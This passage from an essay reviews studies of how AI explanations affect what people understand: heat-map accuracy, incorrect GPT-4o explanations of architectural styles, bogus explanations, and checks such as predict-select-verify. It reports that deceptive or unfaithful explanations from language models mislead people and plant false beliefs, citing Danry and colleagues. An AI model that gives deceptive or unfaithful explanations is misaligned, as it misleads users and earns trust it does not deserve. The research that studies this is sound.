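The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but accuracy at 70% overlap was clearly lower and little better than guessing. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere above 70%, below which hardly anyone works out the rule. The exact figure probably applies only to this task. Shifted highlights are also errors, and deliberate simplifications might do less harm.

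Accurate explanations did not guarantee understanding either. Even with perfect heat maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the graphs correctly, and 11 of those 23 named the wrong rule or none. Some of those 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 70% overlap, 40% of people agreed they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect heat maps.

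In this experiment, the AI was always right, so an explanation that described the AI accurately also described the task accurately. The researchers suggest varying these two kinds of accuracy separately, which would test cases like the bird classifier.

### What people keep from a wrong explanation

The lesson about webbed feet is harmless because it is true of ducks. Language models can also give a right answer but a reason that is false about the subject. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested what people learn when this happens.

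The researchers asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six buildings alone, 12 with one of four kinds of support, and six more alone. The AI's answers were always right. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the incorrect ones attributed features of the other styles to the building. The researchers made sure people couldn't spot the errors by looking at the picture. At the end, people described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. The figures in the table are percentages, and the first column is calculated from the reported gains.

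| Support | Alone, before | With support | Alone, afterwards | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| AI's answer only | 52 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Answer and correct explanation | 59 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 52 | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

Spitzer and colleagues call the result a *misinformation effect*, after experiments in which false information changed people's memories of an event. They describe people as having made the right decisions for the wrong reasons. Their evidence for lasting harm is weaker than this suggests. They predicted that incorrect explanations would leave people less able to classify buildings alone, but the results did not support this. Afterwards, the group with incorrect explanations scored nine points lower than the group with correct ones (p = 0.085), but it had started about seven points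 lower. Both groups improved by similar amounts, and people with incorrect explanations finally scored well above those who had no AI.

The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had read incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). They also scored lower than the other two groups, but these differences were not significant. People may have learned from the correct answers to recognise the styles, but picked up false beliefs about them from the explanations. Participants could also open a correct description of each style while they worked with the AI, which probably limited the harm.

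A test that only counts right answers could miss this kind of harm. Someone might classify six similar buildings correctly and still hold a false belief that leads to mistakes on other buildings, or pass that belief on to others. Spitzer and colleagues also cite a medical diagnosis experiment by Vicente and Matute, in which the AI's advice itself was wrong and people adopted its pattern of errors.

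Wrong explanations can also mislead people while they are using an AI. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and others in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. These results are about what people decide or believe after reading an explanation, and don't show what they can do later without help.

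### When people take a lesson for a report

Suppose a ranger learns about ducks from the bird classifier's explanations, which all mention webbed feet, and assumes that the classifier uses them too. The ranger will expect it to be right whenever the feet are clearly visible. When it mislabels a duck on a lawn as a pheasant, the ranger may believe it over their own judgement. The ranger has correctly learned that ducks have webbed feet, but has also learned to trust the classifier in cases where it fails. This misplaced trust would do much more harm at the zoo, where the classifier is wrong half the time.

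Current teaching methods make this confusion likely. An explanation written from a known answer can read like a description of how someone found that answer, and people rated Li and Yin's altered attributions about as trustworthy as ordinary ones.

People don't always fall for explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues call these "bogus explanations" and compare them with no explanation in a task where people judged whether a song had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants tended to follow their own intuition. But most people already have opinions about songs, while a beginner has less intuition to rely on.

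The simplest remedy is to label the two kinds of text. A lesson could come with a note that it describes ducks and not the classifier, followed by a separate statement of what the classifier uses. Spitzer and colleagues similarly want designers to make it clearer that a language model has constructed its explanation and that the explanation may mislead people. They also suggest flagging or revising explanations that are likely to be wrong before anyone reads them, perhaps using the model's uncertainty. Such checks might catch a false statement about Art Deco, but they wouldn't catch a true statement about ducks that doesn't describe how the classifier works.

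Jacovi and Goldberg propose a check on the explanation itself, called *predict-select-verify*. The model first makes a prediction from the whole input. An explainer then selects part of the input, and the model must make the same prediction from that part alone. For a picture of a duck on a lake, the water would pass, but the feet alone would fail because the classifier predicts "pheasant" when there is no water. But the check shows only that the selected part supports the prediction. In the film review, "disappointed" might well be enough to produce a negative label by itself, so it could pass even though the model had based its label on "Iran".

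Agarwal and colleagues suggest training language models on expert explanations, showing them examples of faithful explanations, and studying their internal mechanisms. Training on expert explanations could backfire, because if the experts explain how they recognise ducks, the model will mention webbed feet whatever features it uses. Mayne and colleagues suggest rewarding a model when its explanations help others predict it, much as Hase and Potts did with step-by-step reasoning. This ties the reward to what the model does, although an explanation that mentions webbed feet would also earn some reward unless the test included enough ducks on grass.

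People may not always need the model's reasons to decide when to trust it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. The study involved 225 people and used fake reviews, satellite images and birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate when working with the AI, partly by helping them notice its failures and partly by leading them to rely on it more where it was better than they were. For the bird classifier, a description might be "It is always wrong about ducks on grass." This doesn't explain the mistakes, but anyone who recognises a duck on grass would know to ignore the classifier.
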